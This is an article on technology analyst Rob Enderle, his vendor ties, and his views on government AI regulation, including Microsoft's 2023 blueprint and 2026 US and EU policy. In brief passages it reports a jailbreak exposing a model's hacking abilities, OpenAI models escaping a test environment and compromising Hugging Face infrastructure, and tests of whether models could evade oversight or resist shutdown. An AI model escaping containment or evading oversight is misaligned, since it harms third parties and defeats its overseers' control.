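# Rob Enderle on Government Regulation of AI

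## Rob Enderle's work and the state of AI regulation

Rob Enderle (born 1954) is an American technology analyst and columnist. He runs the Enderle Group, a small advisory firm he founded in 2003, and has written for the technology trade press for more than twenty years. Several of the companies he has advised now sell artificial intelligence (AI) or the chips and computers it runs on. He has also commented on how governments should deal with AI, notably in a May 2023 column about Microsoft's plan for governing it.

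### Career

Enderle trained mainly in business. The fullest list of his jobs and degrees is in his profile at Torque News, a car-news site he writes for. The profile is promotional and switches to the first person near the end, so it is best read as his own account. It lists degrees in merchandising and business administration, an MBA from California State University, Long Beach (1984), and a qualification in management accounting. It also lists work in the 1970s as a Jaguar mechanic and reserve sheriff's deputy.

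In the 1980s Enderle worked at IBM and at ROLM, a maker of telephone systems that IBM had bought. According to his Network World contributor page, *Rob Enderle*, he managed or reviewed projects in finance, internal audit, marketing, security and competitive analysis. He then became an analyst at Dataquest, a market research firm, where he covered client/server software (programs that divide their work between a user's computer and a central one). In 1996 he moved to the Giga Information Group as a senior research fellow. Forrester Research, a larger competitor, bought Giga, and Enderle kept his title there until he left to start his own firm.

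Mike Cassidy, a columnist at the *San Jose Mercury News*, visited Enderle in January 2009 to find out how a person becomes so widely quoted. According to *Enderle, analyst extraordinaire, is everywhere in Silicon Valley* (Cassidy, 2009), a big story brought Enderle a call every 15 to 30 minutes for about five hours, and he estimated that the press quoted him some 3,500 times in a good year. His author page at the trade magazine eWEEK, *Rob Enderle*, places him among the ten leading analysts in the world, citing a study of 3,960 analysts by a firm called Apollo Research. That study measured press coverage, so it doesn't show whether his forecasts came true.

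Enderle's columns are a better guide to his opinions than his quotations because they give him room to argue, while reporters quote only a sentence or two. The archive of TechNewsWorld, an online technology magazine, includes his March 2004 column on Microsoft's Xbox. According to eSecurity Planet, he began working for the business sites of TechnologyAdvice, the publisher of IT Business Edge, in 2003, and his interests include AI, regulation, litigation and technology in politics. He has also written for Datamation and TechSpective, and AI is now one of his regular subjects. A recent TechSpective column discusses how products from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, may affect publishing and data services.

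### What an industry analyst does, and who pays

An industry analyst studies the market for a class of products, publishes comparisons and forecasts, and advises the companies that make or buy the products. A financial analyst, by contrast, judges whether a company's shares are worth buying. Enderle helps buyers choose vendors, and helps vendors find customers, anticipate changes in technology and plan their marketing.

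Paul Gillin, a writer and media consultant, wrote in *Over-sensitivity at the New York Times* (2006) that nearly every analyst firm depends on vendors for its living. He allowed that a few firms, such as Gartner, also earn a good deal from technology buyers, but he thought that most could not survive in their existing form without vendors' money. Vendors pay for advice and for research they can use in their advertising. A vendor that commissions a report often reviews it before publication, according to an article that the mailing list Information Security News circulated in 2006. The article's example is a 47-page paper by the firm Security Innovation that disclosed Microsoft's funding at the bottom of page 6.

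Enderle told Cassidy that he worked almost entirely on retainer, with clients paying a standing fee rather than a price for each job. This gave them fewer chances to reward or punish him by granting or withholding contracts. A business manager negotiated his terms. Enderle called the arrangement "an imperfect dance".

The *New York Times* took a stricter view in November 2006. After Enderle made two favorable remarks in an article on the Xbox, its editors published a note saying they would not have asked him for comment had they known he worked for Microsoft. Gillin thought the note was unfair because Enderle disclosed the connection on his website. Gillin argued that the paper would have no analysts left to quote if it applied the same standard to everyone, and that analysts usually work for competing vendors, which keeps them honest. A reply on Influencer Relations, a blog about the analyst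 trade, titled *Over-sensitivity at the New York Times?*, agreed that Gillin's point was generally true but said it had exceptions.

### The companies he has advised

The evidence about Enderle's clients comes from different years, and much of it comes from Enderle himself. He opened eWEEK columns from about 2004 with disclaimers naming the clients related to his subject. Cassidy named Cisco, Microsoft and Intel as clients in 2009. Digital Trends' author page *Rob Enderle*, from about 2013, lists him as a member of several computer makers' advisory councils, panels of outsiders that a company consults about its plans. The most recent source, the Torque News profile, lists four companies that his firm has guided.

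| Company | Tie | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Client | eWEEK; Cassidy; Torque News |
| IBM | Employer in the 1980s; later a client | Torque News; eWEEK |
| Intel | Client | eWEEK; Cassidy; Torque News |
| Dell | Client; advisory council | eWEEK; Torque News; Digital Trends |
| AMD | Client; advisory council | eWEEK; Digital Trends |
| HP | Client; advisory council | eWEEK; Digital Trends |
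| Lenovo | Client; advisory council | Torque News; Digital Trends |

Enderle's author pages at three more outlets, IT Business Edge, Datamation and TechSpective, all have the same paragraph, which lists Microsoft, HP, IBM, Dell, AMD, Intel and others as companies he has worked "for and with" for over 20 years. Network World has a similar list but places the work in his years at Giga and Forrester. None of these pages gives an end date for any contract, so readers can't tell from them which companies were paying him when he wrote a particular column.

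### Self-regulation, and law that industry helps to write

Self-regulation means that companies set and enforce rules for their own conduct without a legal duty to do so. For example, a developer might test its models for dangerous abilities because its own policy requires it. Voluntary commitments are legally non-binding promises that companies make to a government. They put companies on record, but a company that breaks one risks little more than embarrassment.

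The situation is different when companies help write the law by commenting on bills, sending experts to drafting committees and publishing their own proposals, as Microsoft did in its five-point blueprint of May 2023. The result may suit the companies that shaped it. If they gain so much influence that the rules serve them instead of the public, this is called regulatory capture. But once a legislature passes the text, it is still law, and an authority can penalize any company that breaks it, including those that did not help draft it.

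### The EU AI Act

The European Union has gone furthest with binding law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates uses of AI according to their risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. It classes other uses as high-risk, including some in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and assess each system before selling it. Chatbots and deepfakes face lighter transparency rules: users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must be labeled. Most other software, such as spam filters, faces almost no new requirements.

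General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and similar products, did not fit this scheme well because one model can serve thousands of uses. The Act therefore puts duties on the model's developer. Developers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

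These duties arrive in stages. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. In August 2026, the transparency duties began to apply and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due that month too, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by safety law, such as machinery.

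### Federal action in the United States

Congress has passed no comparable statute, and federal policy has mostly changed with the president. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety-test results to the government. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders, and Donald Trump revoked this one in January 2025, on the first day of his second term.

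Trump had promised to leave the industry alone, but in June 2026 his administration intervened more abruptly than Biden's ever had. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that Amazon warned officials of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that could expose the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos, and imposed export controls so strict that the company took both offline altogether.

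Few people defended the procedure. Adam Gleave, head of the research firm FAR.AI, called it "very ad hoc". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a policy center at Georgetown University, wanted a technically capable agency rather than control by industry or government alone. She considered the AI laws of New York, California and Illinois a good first step. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that month that even the companies had second thoughts, with executives at leading AI developers telling Politico that improvised oversight did more damage than anything Biden had proposed.

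The administration's next step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*. The signatories promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The document is one page long and refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and called it only "a start". None of the seven companies in the table of Enderle's ties signed it.

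On December 3, the White House published the accord's first deadlines, which Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The promises remain voluntary, and the companies have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish.

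*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals from members of Congress that would require more than promises from developers: the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. As of early December 2026, none had become law.

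## Whether government can regulate AI well

Enderle doubts that governments understand AI well enough to regulate it without help, but he wants them to regulate it. He argued this in *The Importance of Microsoft's 5-Point Blueprint for Public Governance of AI*, a column that TechNewsWorld published on May 29, 2023, four days after Microsoft released *Governing AI*. The evidence for his view comes from his columns, because he does not appear to have told reporters how well he thinks lawmakers or agencies understand AI.

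### The argument of May 2023

The column opens with an argument in four steps:

1. AI could do people great good, but misuse or negligence could "terminally damage humanity".
2. Politicians often don't understand technology they have used for years, let alone something that has just reached the market.
3. Governments that act on a problem they don't understand can do more damage than good.
4. It would therefore be foolish to look to governments for a solution "without guidance".

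Enderle says many technology leaders agree on the danger, and he doesn't dispute it. Later in the TechNewsWorld column, he himself warns that an AI in control of critical infrastructure could cause death "at a significant scale". He also has "no doubt" that unguided regulation would hand the opportunity to China.

The conclusion depends on the words "without guidance". If politicians act badly because they lack knowledge, the remedy is to give them that knowledge, and the argument doesn't imply that they should leave AI alone. Enderle himself endorses binding requirements, including extensive testing and human oversight for AI that runs critical infrastructure. He also wants a legal framework to settle who is responsible for an AI's mistakes before lawsuits begin.

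The argument does not specify who should do the guiding. Its premises are consistent with guidance from university researchers, civil servants, a standards body or the companies themselves.

### His examples of government action that backfired

Enderle argues from history, and begins with the breakup of "the old Shell Oil Company", by which he evidently means Standard Oil. He thinks the government was right to penalize the company, but that breaking it up passed control of oil to less friendly parts of the world. The historical evidence for this is weak. The Supreme Court ordered the breakup in 1911, and the resulting companies included the ancestors of Exxon, Mobil and Chevron, which remained among the most powerful oil companies in the world for decades. The producing countries took control mainly in the 1960s and 1970s, when they formed OPEC and nationalized their oil fields, and it is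 hard to see how an intact Standard Oil would have stopped them.

The case of RCA, once the dominant American maker of radios and televisions, better supports Enderle's argument. He says that correcting RCA's dominance moved consumer electronics to Japan. In 1958 RCA settled a federal antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing color-television patents to American competitors for free. This gave RCA more reason to sell licenses abroad, and Japanese manufacturers bought them. Those manufacturers were also very good at making televisions, so the settlement was at most one cause of RCA's decline.

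His "ugliest example" is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress created in 1964 to fight discrimination at work. Enderle argues that unequal education was the bigger problem and that the commission ignored it. Employers under pressure to diversify, he says, then put people into jobs they had too little training for, and when those people failed, it reinforced the prejudice against them. He concludes that the commission "didn't really fix anything", but he gives no figures. Congress also covered schools in other parts of the same law, which it assigned other agencies to enforce, so if the commission neglected education, it was because education was outside its legal remit.

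These examples show that even justified intervention can do harm that nobody foresaw. But officials didn't misunderstand a technology in any of these cases, so it isn't clear that technical guidance would have prevented any of the harm.

### Politicians and expert agencies

Enderle's generalization about politicians is fair. Fortune (2024) reported that lawmakers and Supreme Court justices sometimes concede that they don't understand new technology. The article profiled Don Beyer, a Virginia congressman who enrolled for a master's degree in machine learning at 73. It called him an outlier but also described a wider effort in Congress to learn about AI. Jay Obernolte of California, another exception, has a master's degree in AI and is one of the two House sponsors whom Fortune (2026) names for the FRONTIER Act.

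But legislators seldom write technical rules. They usually set a goal and leave the details to an agency that employs specialists. Enderle praises one such federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the same column. NIST published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. He calls the agency's work "impressive" and the framework good, though incomplete, and he complains that governments overlook tools they already have. So by his own account, the government already had some of the guidance that politicians needed.

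A dedicated AI regulator was also under discussion when Enderle wrote. On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had asked a Senate committee for an agency to license the most capable systems, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, echoed him a few days later, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, still want Congress to create an expert agency. They compare American technology policy to software that has been patched too often, because the government keeps stretching laws meant for other industries. Their diagnosis differs from Enderle's, since even a well-informed official will struggle with a law written for something else.

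Enderle's best reply is that politicians decide what an agency is for, so a confused legislature can create an agency with a confused purpose. The Washington Times (2024) gives an example that would have supported his case better than Standard Oil. The Radio Act of 1927 created a commission to ensure that broadcasts served the "public interest". That vague phrase led to the fairness doctrine, which was meant to balance the viewpoints on the air but, according to the newspaper, chilled free speech for decades.

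AI also poses a difficulty that radio didn't. In an opinion article on his office's website, Rep. Liccardo of California argues that traditional regulation can't contain AI's risks because even the developers cannot predict or explain everything their systems do. This is a problem for both expert agencies and Enderle's remedy, because companies can't pass on an understanding they lack. Enderle noticed something similar in 2024, when he wrote in TechNewsWorld that most vendors were urging customers to deploy AI immediately despite having "little experience".

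### A federal rule he welcomed

In spring 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, part of the Department of Transportation (DOT), adopted a rule requiring automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. Enderle praised the rule in his TechNewsWorld article *New DOT Safety Rule Will Save Electric Car Drivers' Lives*, which ends "Nice work, DOT!"

One reason Enderle cared about collision avoidance was that he had broken his back in a crash. He had driven his electric car into a dark intersection and hit another car at about 15 miles per hour. The airbag knocked him out, his foot pressed the accelerator to the floor, and the car sped up to around 50 before a rock wall stopped it. Enderle believed that manufacturers, left to themselves, would have limited the most advanced collision-avoidance systems to expensive cars until about 2030 or later, so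 he welcomed the government's "forced march".

The rule's history fits his 2023 argument well, because legislators who may have known little about braking sensors got a detailed rule from people who knew a lot. Congress ordered a braking standard in its 2021 infrastructure law and left NHTSA to write it, as the law firm Sidley explains in *NHTSA Adopts Rule Requiring Automatic Emergency Braking on Light Vehicles* (2024). NHTSA then published a draft and took comments. According to another law firm, Hogan Lovells, the agency capped the speeds at which the systems must work after commenters objected that an open-ended requirement would make products very hard to develop. In the final tests, a car must avoid a stopped, slowing or slower vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour, and it must avoid pedestrians in daylight and in the dark.

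If anything, Enderle gave the mandate too much credit. He thought emergency braking could have prevented his injury, but he hit a car crossing his path, and the vehicle tests that Hogan Lovells describes involve cars ahead in the same lane. Tech Brew (2024) reported that about 90% of new vehicles already had the technology under a voluntary agreement, though the mandate added minimum performance standards. Even so, safety groups and insurers quoted by NHTSA cite the agency's own estimate that the rule will save hundreds of lives a year.

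His enthusiasm is consistent with his doubts about AI regulation. Carmakers had years of experience with emergency braking. A track test can show whether a car stops in time, but no comparable test can show that a general-purpose AI model is safe.

### The Pentagon's cloud contract

Enderle had a lower opinion of the government as a buyer of technology. In July 2021 the Pentagon canceled JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion for cloud computing from a single company. *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI*, from the think tank CSIS, recounts that the Pentagon had chosen Microsoft in October 2019 and that Amazon had challenged the award, claiming that the Trump administration had improperly influenced it.

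Enderle wrote about the cancellation twice, and both times he faulted the contract itself. In *Why The Jedi Contract Failed* (July 7, 2021), he called it "poorly thought through" because reliance on one vendor left no backup, and he recommended a combination of IBM, Amazon and Microsoft. (IBM and Microsoft have both been his clients.) In *The Canceled JEDI Contract Made No Economic or Security Sense* (July 13, 2021), he argued that the Pentagon should not have gone to cloud companies at all. He warned that an enemy could attack their data centers and take down civilian customers along with the military, and that employees who disliked defense work might leak secrets. He said the Pentagon could buy equipment as cheaply as any cloud company and build the system itself. He blamed a habit he had seen as a consultant to government, in which agencies hired recent graduates and started "trying to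 do trendy things without thinking them through".

In the second column, Enderle trusts the Pentagon to run an enormous computing project more safely than the industry could, so he does not regard government as hopeless with technology. He complains that officials fail to think, which more information won't necessarily fix.

The two columns also show a problem with relying on guidance, since an official who asked Enderle for advice on July 7 and again on July 13 would have received incompatible answers. Officials need enough knowledge of their own to choose between advisers. In December 2022 the Pentagon divided the replacement contract among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which was closer to Enderle's first answer than to his second.

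### Bad rules or no rules

If good guidance doesn't arrive in time, a government must choose between clumsy rules and none. Enderle's warnings suggest that he would prefer none, but the danger he starts from makes that hard to defend. Unlike the loss of an industry, terminal damage to humanity would be permanent. Suppose crude rules lower the probability of catastrophe by *p*, the catastrophe would do harm *L*, and the rules would do harm *C*. The rules are worth having if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. When *L* is the end of humanity, even a tiny *p* can justify a very large *C*.

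Enderle's best answer is that *p* might be zero or even negative. If American rules push development into a country whose developers take less care, the world bears the burden of the rules and ends up in more danger. Brett Guthrie, who chairs a House committee, has a similar worry. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, quotes him as saying that with too much regulation "industry moves somewhere else". But the safety argument needs evidence that AI built elsewhere would be more dangerous, and Enderle, who describes China as a commercial rival in his column, offers none.

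Enderle could also point to the export controls that led Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026. The order barred all foreign nationals from the models, including Anthropic employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the order's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Two skeptics of AI regulation, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, warned that unexplained orders of this kind would make companies delay new models, according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*. TechTarget reported that foreign users had regained some of their access by the end of the month. Enderle feared this kind of blundering. But officials improvised partly because Congress had given them no procedure for dealing with a dangerous model, so the episode is also an argument for having some rules.

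Ignorance can lead politicians to do too little as well as too much, and in Congress doing too little has so far been more common. In 2025 Congress came close to barring states from regulating AI, and a contributor to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complained that technical experts had little part in drafting the ban. That June, an unnamed policy adviser thought most of Congress did not believe AI companies that said they were working on superintelligence, according to *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a web page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI. By September 2026 technology executives were calling for regulation, but PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found neither Trump nor Congress in a hurry to provide it. Beyer told MeriTalk that Congress had achieved little on AI beyond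 the Take It Down Act, a law against non-consensual intimate images.

The International Center for Law & Economics makes a more careful case for restraint. It wants regulators to act on demonstrated market failures, consider what they could learn by waiting, and give new AI rules an expiry date. This is sensible where mistakes are reversible, but waiting is worth much less if the first clear sign of a failure could be a catastrophe.

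Governments can also learn by making modest rules. The policy proposal *Radical Optionality* recommends reporting requirements, secure disclosure channels and whistleblower protections, so that officials develop expertise without greatly hindering innovation. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to both the EU's AI Office and the public, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The article's full title ends "If We're Lucky", so the case is weak evidence that the Act compels such reports, but it does show how a regulator can get facts without waiting for a company to volunteer a whole plan.

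### Where the guidance would come from

Officials also need people who can interpret those facts, and such people are hard to find outside the industry. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that many of those who really understand AI work for the companies with the most at stake in its regulation. Companies fill the gap by sponsoring briefings with messages that suit them. The same companies also lobby heavily. In a single year, Meta spent $26 million, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI a combined $6 million. Relying on these companies for guidance can lead to regulatory capture.

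Connor Leahy, head of the campaign group ControlAI's American branch, told Axios that "regulation should never come from industry" and that government should have the authority despite its current limitations. The braking rule suggests a less absolute position, since outsiders commented on the draft but NHTSA made the decisions. Enderle was willing to give industry a larger role. In May 2023 he wanted a company to tell the government what the solution should look like, and he thought Microsoft had just done so.

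## Enderle on Microsoft's 2023 plan for governing AI

Microsoft published its blueprint on May 25, 2023, ten weeks after its partner OpenAI released the model GPT-4. The first part makes five proposals to governments, and the second describes Microsoft's internal rules. In his TechNewsWorld column, Enderle goes through the five proposals in order, approves of every one and concludes, "Nicely done!" But he sometimes approves of something rather different from what Microsoft proposed, and he does not discuss the most disputed part of the plan.

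### Building on NIST's framework

Microsoft's first proposal is for governments to start from existing safety frameworks, above all NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and reducing the risks of an AI system. NIST spent a year and a half on the framework, with help from other agencies, civil society groups and several technology companies, including Microsoft.

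Microsoft promised to apply the framework to all its AI services and to have experts from outside the product team attack high-risk systems before release to find their weaknesses, which is known as red teaming. In return it wanted an executive order on federal purchasing. Companies selling the government AI for decisions that affect people's rights or access to services would have to "self-attest" that they follow the framework. An executive order needs no new statute, but this one would let each vendor vouch for itself. A month later, in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, Microsoft's president, Smith, suggested something stricter for the European Union, where suppliers of high-risk systems could have to pass third-party audits.

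Enderle agrees with this proposal. He comes closest to criticizing the plan when he calls the framework "incomplete," but he doesn't say what is missing. He also doesn't discuss self-attestation.

### Safety brakes

The second proposal concerns AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and traffic. New laws would require high-risk AI to have a way to detect unintended behavior and disengage the system. Microsoft compares this safeguard to the elevator brake that Elisha Otis demonstrated in New York in 1854, which caught the car when the cable was cut.

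Enderle supports this proposal most strongly. He wants extensive testing against unlikely problems as well as likely ones, so that the AI "won't jump in and make it worse". He accepts that the government should decide which systems need protection and confine them to licensed data centers.

Microsoft also raises the possibility, which Enderle leaves out, that a sufficiently capable AI might work around its brakes. In response, it cites tests by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, which found that GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could not evade human oversight or resist being shut down. Those results were reassuring about the models of 2023, but they are much less reassuring since OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July 2026.

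### Duties for each layer of the technology

Microsoft's third and most ambitious proposal divides the AI industry into layers and gives each its own legal duties. The top layer is applications, the programs that people use. Microsoft thinks existing law is mostly enough for this layer. For example, a bank that lets AI choose its mortgage customers still may not discriminate by race.

The next layer is foundation models, and Microsoft wants a new agency to license the most capable ones. A developer would have to give notice of large training runs, look for dangerous abilities, have internal and outside experts test the model, and monitor it after release. Microsoft would at first decide which models need a license by the amount of computation used to train them, as the EU later did. It would soon switch to judging models by what they can do, because better algorithms get more ability out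 of the same computation.

The bottom layer is the data centers, whose operators would also need licenses and would have to guard the models against theft. For sensitive uses, they would have to know who their customers are, as banks must under rules against money laundering. They might also have to report any computing job big enough to train a powerful model.

### How the plan would apply to a power grid

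Suppose a utility buys an AI system that decides, minute by minute, how much each power station generates and which lines carry the electricity. The system runs on a highly capable foundation model in a commercial data center. Unlike a chatbot that answers the utility's billing questions, it meets all of Microsoft's suggested criteria for a high-risk system: it affects a large network, directs physical equipment, acts at least partly on its own and could do large-scale harm. The second and third proposals together would divide the work as follows.

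| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Government | Define the high-risk class; license the model and the data center; make sure that testing takes place |
| Developer of the foundation model | Assess and test the model; obtain a license; monitor the model after release |
| Developer of the grid system | Build in a brake that can disengage the AI |
| Utility | Test the whole system in its intended setting; keep people in control; obey existing law |
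| Data center operator | Obtain a license; protect the model; provide a second brake in case the first fails |

Suppose that during a heat wave a faulty sensor gives the AI false readings, and the AI starts cutting off service to a city. The first brake should detect this, disconnect the AI and return control to the utility's engineers. If it doesn't, the data center operator can step in.

The comparison with elevators fails here because a stopped elevator is safe, while a grid has to balance supply and demand continuously. When the brake stops the AI running a grid, engineers or a simpler control system must take over at once, and the brake is of little use without that backup. Enderle may have seen the problem, since he praises an off switch that allows for "elegant termination", but he doesn't explain how it would work.

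If the city loses power, somebody must pay for the damage. The utility may blame the grid system's developer, who may blame the foundation model, whose developer may blame the utility for misusing it. Enderle's whole comment on the third proposal is about this problem. He expects "much litigation", with contradictory rulings and expensive remedies, unless the law first settles who is responsible for what.

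Enderle is right that the question matters, but Microsoft's proposal is mainly about what companies must do before an accident. He never mentions the layers, the licensing of models or the new agency. The only licenses in his column are for data centers that run critical infrastructure. So although he praises the plan as a whole, his column is poor evidence that he wants the government to license AI models.

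### Transparency and partnerships

In its fourth proposal, Microsoft promised to publish a yearly report on how it manages AI. It supported a public register of high-risk systems and labels on some AI-generated content. It also wanted the government to provide computing power for university researchers, who could not afford to train large models themselves. It warned that some information must stay secret, particularly a model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training, because a thief could copy them.

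Enderle says this "just makes sense" and asks how anyone can trust something they can't fully understand. He argues that without transparency people shouldn't trust AI, because they can't check that it will do what they intend. That is a more demanding standard than Microsoft's. A yearly report and a register would show where companies use AI and what precautions they take, but they wouldn't enable anyone to fully understand a model. He also sees academic access mainly as a way to prepare students for work. Microsoft gave a reason that matters more for regulation, which is that independent researchers can study how commercial models behave and help hold their makers to account.

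The fifth proposal is for partnerships in which governments, companies and nonprofits use AI against social problems. Microsoft's main examples are the Christchurch Call, an agreement to stop the spread of terrorist videos, made after the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, and the defense of Ukraine against Russian cyberattacks. Microsoft had given Ukraine $450 million in money and technology. Enderle wants to "emulate the Ukraine example", and adds that making AI benefit society will take oversight. The proposal contains little to dispute because it would put no specific legal duty on anyone.

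### Enderle on companies that police themselves

Enderle's praise for Microsoft's plan is not praise for self-regulation, because Microsoft asked for binding law. It wrote that society shouldn't leave these matters to "good judgment and self-restraint alone". Smith also supported voluntary international codes, but partly as a stopgap until laws such as the EU AI Act took effect. In May 2023, Enderle held that government should make and enforce the rules after industry had shown it what they should look like.

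Enderle (2022) had discussed self-regulation more directly the previous August, in *The Critical Nature of the AI Ethics Advisory Board*. He wrote that most companies lack the money or the internal controls for a serious ethics board. A board without protection from management, he argued, would be "more form than substance", making the company look ethical without changing what it does. He made an exception for IBM, which he credited with a "storied history of behaving ethically". For other companies, he recommended an outside board run by Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI.

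His distrust came partly from experience. As an internal auditor, Enderle says, he found a "huge number" of crimes inside a company he considered among the most ethical in the world. He later worked in a competitive intelligence group, which studied rival firms under strict ethical limits. The company replaced it with a group that had no such limits. The new group got better results for a time but helped destroy the company. Enderle concludes that "strong ethics are simply good business".

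His story also supports the case for regulation by law. If misconduct is profitable at first and does its damage years later, a careless company can take customers from a careful one, which then has a reason to copy it. A law that binds both companies removes much of that pressure, but an outside ethics board does not, because a company can decline to hire one or ignore its advice. Enderle's 2022 remedy was therefore still self-regulation, although stricter than most companies practiced, and he recommended it partly to avoid "government intervention".

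An earlier column, *IBM and the Critical Need for a Trustworthy AI* (Enderle, 2019), was friendlier to regulators. It praised IBM for developing ways to measure whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups. Enderle had learned from an IBM researcher that systems often became less accurate for white men as they became more accurate for minorities, and he blamed regulation for much of this. He still wanted regulators to "remain engaged" and change the rules as the technology improved.

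Others have taken firmer positions on both sides. City Journal has supported self-regulation, arguing that legal texts go out of date faster than technology. By contrast, in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Griffin (2023) compared AI companies' assurances to those that accompanied the rise of the internet and social media. Griffin was head of public policy at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Enderle shares City Journal's worry about clumsy government and much of Griffin's distrust of companies, which helps explain why he liked a plan for AI laws from a company he trusted.

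### What Microsoft stood to gain

An obvious objection to the plan is that a company can benefit from rules it drafts. Connor Leahy of ControlAI told Axios in June 2026 that regulation should never come from industry, and compared it to sport, where the referee can't also be a player. Microsoft offered to help governments decide which models need a license and what developers must do to get one. Even if it sincerely recommended the safety tests it already ran, it could profit when governments required its rivals to pay for the same tests.

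Licenses also tend to favor large companies because much of the cost is fixed. Suppose compliance costs a developer $20 million a year. Microsoft, which took in about $212 billion in the year to June 2023, would spend less than 0.01% of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, warned that broad AI regulation could keep new companies out of the market. Data center licenses could also help Microsoft because it rents out data centers and had built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained GPT-4.

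Microsoft anticipated some of this, saying that licenses should cover only a small number of very advanced models and that an infrastructure operator could qualify with its own data center. But a high threshold invites the opposite complaint, that the rules cover too little. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research center critical of the industry, pointed out that OpenAI asked for regulation only of models above some threshold, which left out everything it was already selling. She thinks companies support narrow rules to prevent bolder ones. Her criticism fits Microsoft less well, because the blueprint uses GPT-4, which was already on sale, as an example of a highly capable model. Still, Microsoft didn't specify the threshold, so which models need a license would depend on who sets it.

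The main reply is that governments need the companies' knowledge. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) published an argument that most expertise in advanced AI safety was still inside the companies building it. Microsoft admitted in 2023 that developers had sometimes discovered the limits of a model's abilities only after letting users try it. An agency that refused to listen to developers would miss such discoveries.

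This is a good reason to take evidence from companies, but not to let them choose the threshold or certify themselves. The Fortune article favors gradually moving expertise from the companies to independent evaluators comparable to financial auditors. Speaking to Axios, Georgetown policy researcher Helen Toner proposed assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, instead of waiting for a release, when commercial pressure to hurry is strongest. She also wanted outside audits backed by legal liability.

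Enderle doesn't answer the objection, or even mention that Microsoft had an interest in the outcome. He presents the plan as "an excellent lesson" in how to get leaders to address a problem. Yet in 2022 he had insisted that a company's ethics advisers be independent of it and "incorruptible". By that standard, a government should not rely on Microsoft for advice about how to regulate the company.

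### His ties to Microsoft

The omission is awkward because Microsoft has been one of Enderle's clients. The column discloses no connection, and the biographical note under it says his firm serves the technology industry but names no companies. The note under his 2022 column on ethics boards does list Microsoft among the companies he has worked with. In a 2015 TechSpective article written from a Microsoft conference, he said he had been a launch analyst for Windows since Windows 95 and credited this with much of his career.

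It isn't clear whether Microsoft was paying Enderle in May 2023, and he had disagreed with the company before. Linux Today's *Microsoft, Rob Enderle, and Their Conflicting Perceptions of Reality* quotes an internal email in which a Microsoft employee called him "dug in" and unwilling "to acknowledge reality". The next day Enderle took the dispute to Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive.

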